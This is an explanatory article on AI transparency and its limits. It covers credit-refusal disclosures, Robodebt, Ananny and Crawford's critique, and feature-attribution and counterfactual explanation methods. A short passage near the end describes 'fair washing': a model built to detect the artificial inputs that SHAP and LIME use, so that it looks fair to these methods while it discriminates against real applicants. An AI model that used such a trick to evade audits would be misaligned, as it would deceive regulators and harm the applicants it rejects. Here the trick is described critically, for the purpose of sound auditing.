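# Transparency as a remedy for AI harms, and its limits

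## What AI transparency means and how it is meant to reduce harm

AI transparency means making information about an AI system, its use or its results available to people outside the team that runs it. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed it as a remedy for many harms caused by AI systems, including unfair refusals, undetected errors and discrimination. They reason that people who can see what a system does can object to it, and that organisations take more care when others can see what they are doing. Laws in the European Union and some US states are now based on this reasoning.

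Transparency has no settled meaning. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) collects seven definitions from different fields. In public policy, transparency tends to mean telling consumers in plain language what happens to their data. Scientists who worry about reproducibility want enough detail to rebuild a system and get the same performance. Disclosure and explanation are narrower terms. A disclosure is a particular piece of information that an organisation publishes or hands over. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a certain output or how it works in general, whether or not anyone outside the organisation ever receives it.

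### What a bank could tell a refused applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a loan online, and the bank turns her down within seconds because a scoring system rated her a poor risk. The system uses a model, a mathematical procedure that turns inputs (her income, her debts, how long she has lived at her address) into an output, here a score. A computer fitted the model to training data, here records of past borrowers that show whether they repaid.

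The model is only one part of the decision to refuse her. Somebody at the bank chose the score below which applications fail. Another company may have supplied her payment history, and an employee may or may not have the authority to overrule the result. Researchers use the term sociotechnical system for a model together with the people, rules, data and organisations that determine what it does in practice. The woman is an affected person, which means someone about whom the system makes or informs a decision, whether or not they use it.

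At a minimum, the bank could notify the applicant that it used an automated system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, requires a business to give notice before it lets automated technology materially influence a decision about lending, housing, employment or several other matters. A prominent link or posting close to the transaction is enough. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. The applicant learns from such a notice that she may have something to ask about, but not why her application failed.

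Another kind of disclosure gives the applicant the reasons for her particular refusal. US lenders have had to give applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of consumer lending, the lender must give the principal reasons, these must be factors that the system actually scored, and more than four are unlikely to help. One accepted way to pick them is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she falls furthest short. If she earned 10 points for length of residence against an average of 25, and 30 for income against an average of 32, the letter lists residence. But the lender need not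 describe how or why the factor counted against her, so a lawful and accurate letter can say only "length of residence", and she may still not understand the refusal.

European law requires more, as a case from Austria shows. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated very good credit, although its actual profiling had rated her not creditworthy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data, mainly so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula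 nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

In its press summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The letter from a US lender is closer to a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. Either kind of explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed, because CK could hardly dispute a bad rating using documents that described a good one.

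Documentation covers the whole system rather than a single refusal. Developers often put it in a model card or system card, which describes how they built and tested a model or product and where it fails. Colorado's act requires the developer of a scoring system to give the bank documentation of its intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, along with instructions for human review. The refused applicant has no right to these documents, but she can ask the bank for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data that went into it. The EU's AI Act will also impose documentation duties on high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, but lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

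Published test results can show how often the system is wrong and about whom, which neither the applicant's letter nor a general description would reveal. If the system refuses reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood twice as often as those from another, no single applicant can find that out by studying her own case. An audit is a test of this kind, done against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built the system. Colorado's list of what developers must hand over does not include test results.

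A bank can post a notice without understanding its own model, but reasons and documentation are harder to produce when the model is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) draws on the researcher Jenna Burrell's account of three sources of this opacity. A company or state may deliberately keep the workings secret, the reader may lack the technical skill to follow them, or the mathematics may not correspond to the way people reason, in which case even an expert with full access could not follow it. CK faced the first of these, because Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret. A court can order a firm to open its files, and training can improve a reader's skill, but neither makes the mathematics of a large model understandable.

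The CFPB concluded from this, in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), that lenders could not use a model too complex to yield specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods which approximate a model after the fact need to be checked for accuracy, which may not be possible. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025 along with 66 other documents. In *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the SBA Office of Advocacy described the withdrawal as not necessarily final. Regulation B still requires lenders to give reasons.

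### The chain from disclosure to correction

A disclosure repairs nothing by itself. For the loan applicant to end up with a sound decision, five things have to happen in order:

1. The bank or the developer publishes the information or hands it over.
2. The right person sees it.
3. That person understands it.
4. That person acts on it.
5. The action leads to a correction, of her case or of the system.

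Some definitions of transparency already contain part of this chain. *The AI Transparency Cycle* (2023), a post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, defines transparency as what someone can perceive, comprehend and act on, which covers links two to four. The post cites the privacy statements of large technology companies, which run well beyond 10,000 words, as an example of information that is available but not accessible.

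The last step is contestation, which means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. Colorado's act gives an applicant refused by a bank a way to correct inaccurate personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", a review by a person with authority to override the outcome. It does not require the bank to correct a score or a prediction. The reviewer must not default to the system's output. This condition is meant to reduce overreliance, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

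If each of the five links holds 70% of the time, given that the one before it held, the whole chain holds 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. The 70% is illustrative, and real links will differ. Because each figure is conditional on the previous link, the multiplication does not assume that the links are independent. Making one link perfect, for example by sending letters that every reader understands, raises the total only to 24%. For the chain to hold half the time, every link has to hold about 87% of the time. If any one link holds 10% of the time, the chain holds at most 10% of the time.

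This calculation covers one person and one decision, so it somewhat understates the benefit of transparency. A fault in a model usually affects many people, and one successful complaint might fix it for all of them. Suppose ten applicants each have an independent 24% chance of getting through the four remaining links. If the bank discloses, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 94%. Allowing for the 30% chance that the bank discloses nothing, it is about 66%. These figures are probably too high, because a letter that confuses one applicant will probably confuse others too, but a disclosure may still work if only one applicant can understand and use it.

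CK kept pursuing her case, but it stalled, and she was left without an explanation she could use. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information. The enforcement authority then decided that the firm had already done enough, though it had sent her nothing more. The Court of Justice ruled five years and four months after the Austrian court's decision and sent the matter back to a court in Vienna.

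The applicant or any other member of the public can read a disclosure and respond by complaining, switching lender or voting. Intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, regulators and courts can also act on disclosures, and they have more time and skill and sometimes privileged access. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on intermediaries in dealing with trade secrets. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. An intermediary can therefore check a claim that the firm would never publish, but the applicant then depends on an official taking up her case.

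The chain can be shorter still when an organisation corrects itself before it publishes. A bank that knows it will have to give reasons may check its own model, find a factor it would be embarrassed to put in a letter, and remove it. The CFPB named this as one purpose of the US rule, citing courts' reasoning that lenders who must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. This can reduce harm even if no applicant opens the letter, and the 17% figure does not measure this effect. It seems to need a believable threat that someone could read the disclosure and use it against the organisation, so it still depends partly on the other links.

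### Why the principle spread, and two claims about it

Transparency was the most common principle in an early count of AI ethics guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from companies, research institutions and public bodies. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, transparency appeared in 87% of them, ahead of justice and fairness at 81%. Some later counts put privacy first, but transparency remains near the top.

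Transparency's appeal partly predates AI. Larsson and colleagues trace the idea to anti-corruption policy of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They say that the word's association with openness adds to its appeal, and that policy documents often present transparency as a path to accountability. Vagueness probably helped too, since a company and its critics can both endorse transparency while meaning different things by it. Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe in 2020 and found that most guidelines supported making AI transparent to avoid problems, but that it was unclear how to achieve this. Wide agreement on the principle is therefore weak evidence that any given disclosure works.

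Researchers often claim that transparency is sociotechnical, meaning that whether a disclosure reduces harm depends on people and institutions as much as on the model. HIIG argues that no single actor can make a system transparent, because a data scientist often does not know the legal and ethical risks and a lawyer cannot find them by reading code. The claim can be tested. If it is wrong, better explanations of models should reduce harm even when the staff, complaint channels and regulators stay the same.

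The other claim is that one form of disclosure cannot serve every system and reader. Mei and colleagues argue that groups differ in expertise and in what they need to know, and that too much detail can overload readers and lower their trust. Colorado's legislators similarly found that what people should receive after being refused may vary by sector, such as between lending and health care, and left the state's attorney general to set the details by rule.

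There is also a good case for uniformity. In 2022 the CFPB took the position that the same duty applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, so a lender cannot escape it by choosing a more obscure model. A common format would also let a regulator or a journalist compare lenders. Some of this disagreement may be only apparent, because a single legal duty to be intelligible can still produce different letters for different people. A single disclosure that the applicant, the regulator and the bank's own engineers could all use about equally well would count against the claim that different audiences need different disclosures.

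## Why the harm often lies outside the model

Much of the case for treating transparency as sociotechnical goes back to Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2016). They criticize the reasoning they find behind most calls to open up algorithms. According to this reasoning, observing a system gives insight, which becomes knowledge, which lets the observer govern the system and hold its owners to account. On this view, the more a company reveals, the closer an observer comes to the truth about its system.

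Ananny and Crawford trace this faith in visibility to the eighteenth century. Sweden gave publishers a right of access to government records in 1766, and in the 1790s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that people behave better the more strictly others watch them. But visibility gives power to whoever can use it, which is not always the public. Eighteenth-century New York, for example, made enslaved people carry lamps if they went out after dark without a white companion.

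Their chain is shorter than the five links from publication to correction. It goes directly from seeing to governing and leaves out whether the observer can do anything.

### Ten limitations, and looking across a system

Some of the ten limitations that Ananny and Crawford describe concern what happens after people have looked. Exposure often works through shame, so it has little effect on an organisation that can tolerate being shamed. Their example is the trade in personal data, which has so far withstood calls to open it up. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and judge its significance, as if they were shoppers in a market where everyone is fully informed. Ananny and Crawford find little good evidence that transparency reliably builds trust, and they point out that designers sometimes withhold details because they distrust the people who would read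 them.

Publishing information can also do harm or mislead. Openness can expose vulnerable people to powerful ones, and the networks that helped people escape slavery in the United States depended on secrecy. An organisation can bury what matters under everything else it releases. Professionals may make a show of openness to protect their authority, and tobacco companies used public scientific information to keep producing rival explanations of their products' effects. Disclosure can also be partial, though debates about transparency tend to present total secrecy and total openness as the only options. Edward Snowden, for example, leaked files on US surveillance to journalists he trusted and let them decide which ones the public needed to see.

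Transparency is also limited because people can see the parts of a system without understanding it. Research on learning suggests that people understand complex things by changing them and watching what happens. Even a system's makers sometimes cannot explain a result. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the design could not pinpoint the fault. A system also changes over time, so its code and training data would describe only one version of it.

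Some of these objections weaken the case for transparency more than others. If a system keeps changing, its owner can publish information about it more often, and if outsiders can inspect a system but still not understand it, they can ask to run experiments on it. But no amount of disclosure helps when the organisation can ignore what people learn. *Transparent to whom*, a paper on algorithms and their audiences, adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

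Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it. They treat an algorithm as one part of an assemblage of code and data, together with the people, institutions and habits that give them effect. Each limitation of transparency then becomes a question about that assemblage. If shame does not work, investigators should ask who has the power to ignore it. If even the builders do not understand the system well enough to describe its failures, investigators should ask whether anyone should deploy it, or build it at all.

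They support this with a pragmatist theory of truth, on which people arrive at truth through their relations and disputes rather than by looking. The practical advice does not seem to need the theory, because someone who thinks that facts are there to be found can agree that many of the important ones are in contracts, staffing plans and legal files.

The advice is hard to apply because it gives investigators questions but no procedure, and *Seeing without knowing* does not test whether asking them reduces harm. Nine years later, *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) still found that most work on explaining AI was too technical for lay people, covered only the inside of the model, and gave nobody a way to change anything. The paper calls transparency meaningful when it is feasible to produce, connects to people's lives, and supports action.

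### Showing what colleagues did with a system's advice

In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues turned a version of this idea into an on-screen display for workers. They describe a software company whose tool recommends prices. A seller reads the tool's explanation of its recommendation, finds it sound, submits the bid and loses the client to a competitor. The explanation may have been perfectly faithful to the model. But the client might have had a tight budget, or a pandemic might have changed the market, and the seller's colleagues might have known this even though the model had no data on it.

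They propose social transparency as a remedy. Next to the recommendation, the user sees who received the system's advice in earlier cases, what they did with it and how that turned out, when they did it, and why. This discloses how people use the system but doesn't explain the model. The four items came from workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies.

To explore the idea, Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people from six companies who used, designed or built AI systems. Each participant played a seller pricing software for a client. The screen first showed a recommended price of $100 and a feature attribution listing inputs such as cost and sales targets. Participants named a price and rated their confidence out of 10. The interviewer then showed them how many teammates had sold at the recommended price, followed by three earlier cases with comments. In one, a director had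 sold below cost to keep a customer.

After reading the cases, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Participants said that what had happened and why mattered much more than who had done it and when.

It is hard to say whether these decisions were better. The client was fictional, so there was no correct price, and there was no comparison group. The researchers had also written the comments, at least one of which pointed towards a discount. The interviews show that people respond to their colleagues' experience, at least in a role play, and that it makes them more confident, which doesn't help if the colleagues were wrong. Ehsan and colleagues describe the results as formative rather than evaluative.

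The participants also worried about surveillance by managers, copying whoever was most senior, reading hundreds of comments instead of three, and finding time to write them. A security analyst said that knowing a colleague had done something similar with the AI's advice "distributes the risk". That could give an employee the courage to overrule a bad recommendation, or just as easily lead a whole team into the same mistake.

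In the bank from the earlier example, a loan officer might read that colleagues had overruled low scores for people who had recently moved for work, and that these borrowers had repaid their loans. This information would help an applicant whom the bank had refused because of her length of residence, even though she would never see it. A feature attribution would show the officer only that length of residence had counted against the applicant.

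### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows how much can go wrong around a simple calculation. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The system compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared to the Department of Human Services when they claimed benefits. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights of the employment period. It recorded an overpayment whenever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit. The Royal Commission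 described the automation as an extremely rigid system of business rules (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports $16,900 for the whole year, which the system averages to $650 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150 (both figures are illustrative), she appears to have been overpaid by $250 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $3,250 in all. A 10% penalty brings the bill to $3,575, although she owes nothing.

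By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

The department's debt notices did not explain the calculation to recipients, and staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the first letters so that people would respond online. Ministers and officials had less excuse for not knowing. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

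The flaw soon became public. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Many cases of people who plainly did not owe the money appeared in newspapers and on social media. The Royal Commission judged that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it.

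Glenn (2017) had access to the inside of the system when he examined it as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. His report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, explains averaging in plain language and acknowledges that it overstated some debts. After examining the business rules, though, he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. He found the letters unclear and recommended, among other things, that the department tell people clearly that it might average their income and how this could affect the debt. He thus treated a calculation with no proper legal basis largely as a problem of explanation and service. The department had already begun to improve its letters, and averaging continued for another two and a half years.

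Part of the reason is that officials misled him. On 11 March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) published its findings about six people involved in the scheme. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

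Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's report. The Department of Social Services first sent the Ombudsman, Glenn, a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, it also sent him the 2014 warning, but claimed that the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concern. The Royal Commission found this claim untrue and said that it made no sense in any case. Glenn had therefore seen the rule and the legal objection to it, but he chose not to question in his report whether averaging was lawful.

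A clear explanation in the first letter would have prevented some of the harm. Glenn found that many people did not realise the system would average their income unless they entered it fortnight by fortnight, which a person with payslips could have done. But the scheme reached back about five years, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and many of the letters went to old addresses, where a clearer explanation would not have reached the people who needed it. A clearer letter also could not have made the calculation lawful.

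Some people managed to challenge their debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside a number of them because an average could not by itself prove what anyone had earned. The department obeyed each ruling in that case but otherwise ignored it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. Published rulings would have shown recipients what happened when other people disputed the same output, much like the record Ehsan and colleagues propose for office workers.

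The scheme ended only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019 and the government's Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts.

The same agency, now called Services Australia, had a similar problem with income apportionment. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes how the agency spread a person's pay across the days of two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when the person had earned the money, or when work periods and benefit periods did not line up. It did this in situations where the law did not allow it. Even with a faithful explanation of the calculation, a recipient would need to know social security law to notice that it was unlawful. Because the same agency made a similar error in Robodebt,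 the case adds only a little independent support for Ananny and Crawford's argument.

### The case for looking inside anyway

Robodebt is a favourable case for their argument because its central fault can be stated in one sentence, and a welfare organisation did so within months. A model that has learned its rules from data may contain an equally serious fault that nobody suspects, and which would therefore not appear in any memo or legal advice.

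Suppose a coding error makes the bank's system treat some applicants' monthly incomes as annual ones. The system will refuse these applicants even if the bank has honest managers, good lawyers and a generous complaints process. A careful reviewer might reverse one refusal, but only someone who inspects the code or the data will find the cause and everyone else it affected. A biased input poses a similar problem. Comparing refusal rates can show that the system turns down reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood too often, but to fix this, someone has to work out which input is responsible.

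Robodebt also had faults of this sort. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. It also mishandled certain allowances. Reading the statute would not have revealed these faults, and the department launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its trials.

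Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, and deny only that access is enough. The remaining dispute is mostly about where to look first and how much to expect from access. Robodebt cannot settle this, because it is a single scandal and is well documented partly because it was so bad. It therefore doesn't show how often harm starts outside the model.

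The secrecy around Robodebt is the stronger reason to defend transparency. Had Cabinet seen the 2014 advice, it would at least have known that the proposal probably needed a change in the law. Such a change would have rewritten past entitlements, and the Royal Commission thought it would have met opposition from parliament and the public. If the tribunal had published its rulings, a lawyer with one Robodebt client could have relied on decisions in favour of other people.

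Disclosure also seems to have changed what victims received. The government first settled their class action in 2021, which led to payments of about A$112 million. That settlement did not reflect information that the Royal Commission later uncovered, as SBS notes. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside orders it had made in 2021 and approved a new settlement. The government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, more than four times the earlier payments.

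The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) itself asked for more openness, including about the software. It recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted a body with the power to audit such systems, a clear path to review for the people affected, and publication of the tribunal's important first-level rulings. Finally, it recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation.

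Together, these recommendations fit Ananny and Crawford's position better than they fit a simple defence of opening the black box. Most of what the commission wanted made public was advice, rulings and reasons, and it paired publication with duties to act. An episode from 2018 shows why the duties matter. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, had published an article arguing that averaging was unlawful. A tribunal member relied on it in a ruling, and this time the ruling reached the Department of Social Services, which asked outside solicitors for advice. In August 2018 the solicitors advised in a draft that the law did not permit the department to work out entitlements by averaging. The published criticism had reached the people who could stop the scheme, but they never had the draft finalised, and averaging went on for another 15 months.

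The Royal Commission recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft should have to record its reasons. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that reforms of this kind protect individual rights better and show some promise against wider harms, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The commission itself had named one likely cause, a political habit of treating people on benefits as a cost to the taxpayer. It said politicians largely set such attitudes and called on them to lead a change.

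## How explanations of a model are made and where they mislead

Robodebt's averaging rule was easy to state, but many newer systems have no rule that can be stated in a sentence. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and a computer adjusts the numbers in those layers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit past data. Anyone explaining why such a model refused an application has to construct the explanation, and two respected methods can give the applicant conflicting reasons for the refusal.

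### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid this problem by using a model simple enough to read. The traditional one is a scorecard, a table that gives points for each factor. The lender adds up the points and approves anyone who reaches the pass mark. The refused applicant in the earlier example had 10 points for length of residence and 30 for income. Suppose she has another 45 for everything else and the pass mark is 100, which leaves her 15 short. If the table gives 25 points for five years at one address, she can work out that a pay rise worth two points wouldn't be enough, but that she would pass if she stayed at her address until she had lived there for five years.

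A short list of if-then rules is just as easy to follow. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Such an explanation is faithful because it is the calculation the model performs. This only works for small models, since a scorecard with 300 factors is too long to follow even if it is public.

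### How feature attribution shares out a decision

For models too complex to read, many engineers use feature attribution. One of the most common methods is Lundberg and Lee's SHAP. It divides the model's output among the applicant's details, using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from a baseline, usually the model's average output over many people. It then fills in the applicant's own details one at a time and records how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which details are already in place, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. As a formula, the share of factor i is:

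φᵢ = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

There are n factors. The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i, and s is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has the applicant's real values for the factors in S and baseline values for the rest. The second bracket measures how much the output changes when factor i joins the others. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the n factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

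The argument for this formula is that it is the only one that meets three reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline, a missing factor must get nothing, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor counts for more. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley's formula meets all three, at least among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares.

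In practice the software has to approximate. Twenty factors form more than a million sets, so it tries a sample of them. Most models also cannot accept missing values, so the software fills them in with values from other people, often assuming that the factors are independent. It may therefore run the model on data describing an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

For a scorecard, each factor's share reduces to the applicant's points minus the average points. This is almost exactly the Regulation B method described earlier, except that the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed. In her case, residence gets −15 and income −2. US lenders were using a form of feature attribution long before anyone applied it to neural networks. The method works well on a scorecard because the points add up, but less well when the effect of one factor depends on another.

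### Two rules with the same explanation

Imagine a bank that looks only at income and debt. Under Rule A it refuses a loan if income is low and debt is high. Under Rule B it refuses if either is true.

| Applicant's situation | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income, low debt | Approve | Approve |
| Low income, low debt | Approve | Refuse |
| Adequate income, high debt | Approve | Refuse |
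| Low income, high debt | Refuse | Refuse |

An applicant with a low income and high debt is refused under both rules. To find the Shapley shares, we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and use someone with neither problem as the baseline.

Under Rule A, filling in her low income first changes nothing. Adding her high debt then triggers the refusal, so debt gets all the responsibility. In the opposite order, income gets all of it, so the average is one half each. Under Rule B, whichever factor is filled in first triggers the refusal and gets all the responsibility, so the average is again one half each.

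Her letter would therefore attribute the refusal half to income and half to debt under both rules. But she needs to fix only one of them under Rule A and both under Rule B. If she pays off only her debt under Rule B and reapplies, the bank will refuse her again. The attribution is faithful in both cases because the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether she has to fix one problem or both.

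A different baseline changes the numbers but doesn't help her much. If half of all applicants have low incomes and half have high debts, independently of each other, and the calculation starts from the average applicant, each factor gets 3/8 under Rule A and 1/8 under Rule B. A statistician who knew the baseline could infer the rule from these values, but an applicant would just see two equal numbers.

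Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that when importance weights attribute a loan refusal mainly to annual income and loan amount, the applicant cannot tell whether changing one of them, or even both, would be enough to reverse it. They add that a factor can affect the score without affecting the decision. For example, if a smaller loan would cut someone's predicted chance of default from 30% to 27%, but the bank refuses everyone above 20%, the applicant would still be refused.

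### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation deals with the decision directly. Write x for the applicant's details, f for the bank's decision procedure and x′ for an altered version of her details. The task is then to solve this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

The function d measures how big the change is. Under Rule A this gives "a higher income" or "a lower debt", whichever counts as the smaller change, and under Rule B it gives both together. She now has the right advice under either rule.

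Somebody has to choose d, however, and no fact about the model determines how to weigh €1,000 of extra income against €1,000 of repaid debt. The chosen d must also exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming ten years younger. Under Rule A, a letter that named only income would be true but would mislead an applicant who cannot earn more but could easily sell her car to pay off the debt.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs that flips the decision when changed and contains no smaller set that would do so. This definition doesn't require measuring distance. Under it, Rule A yields two explanations, {income} and {debt}, and Rule B yields one, {income, debt}. A complex model can yield a great many explanations, so they propose ranking them by relevance to the reader. But if the bank does the ranking, it can leave out any that would embarrass it.

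A counterfactual also describes only the model. The bank can rerun its model to confirm that a higher income would have led to approval, but this does not show that people who earn more repay more reliably, and it does not commit the bank to using the same model when the applicant comes back in a year. Because a counterfactual focuses on what the applicant could change, it can distract from whether that factor should count at all.

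### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used attribution methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan case differ on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

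The data scientists cared about which factors ranked highest, their order and the direction of their effects. They did not expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' concerns into measures. The simplest is the fraction of top factors that two explanations share, so two top-five lists with three factors in common score 0.6. They then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data.

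They also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. These are small samples, but the participants were the specialists a bank's lawyers would ask for the reasons to put in a letter.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may answer different questions. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple straight-line model to the complex model's behaviour close to one applicant, whereas SHAP compares her with a baseline that may be far away. An applicant can't tell from a refusal letter which question the bank asked, and a bank that can choose its method has some control over the reasons it gives.

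*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a more practical approach, which is to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. The developer controls how much disagreement remains. This would make letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, as the two-rule example shows for any method that reports equal shares.

Explanation methods can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that standard statistics linked to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same problem. It cites many reports of feature attribution and other methods producing plausible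 explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters were still random. Running a method on an untrained network is therefore an easy check. If the explanation looks much like the one for the trained network, it probably reveals little about what the trained network learned.

### Innocent explanations of unfair models

SHAP and LIME explain a model by feeding it altered inputs, many of which describe people who could not exist. The model's outputs for these inputs affect the explanation but no real decision. A dishonest developer could therefore build a system that uses ethnicity to judge real applicants and something harmless to judge the artificial ones. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that both methods can be manipulated in this way, including for "fair washing", or making an unfair model look fair.

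An explanation can mislead without anyone cheating. A bank may leave ethnicity out of its model but include postcode, which can stand in for it. A faithful explanation would then list "postcode", which looks harmless. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note the opposite error in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, where an explanation can make a model seem to depend on race when it actually depends on a correlated factor such as age.

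An auditor who compares refusal rates for real, creditworthy applicants from different groups does not need the explanation and is harder to deceive in this way. So an attribution that shows no sign of bias is poor evidence that a model is fair, and regulators should not accept it in place of test results.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution methods can mislead even when they are implemented well and used in good faith. Their result covers every method that is both complete and linear. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. Linearity means that when factors do not interact, each one gets the share it would get alone. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, a common method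 that adds up how sensitive the output is along a path from the baseline to the real input.

Completeness can hide how a score would respond to a change in income. For example, two hypothetical banks score people on income alone. Both give an applicant who earns €30,000 a score of 40, and the average score at both is 50, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be −10 at each bank. At the first bank, the score rises steadily with income. At the second, it dips between €30,000 and €35,000, perhaps because past borrowers in that range repaid less often, and then rises. A small raise would improve the applicant's score at the first bank and lower it at the second, but the attributions are identical.

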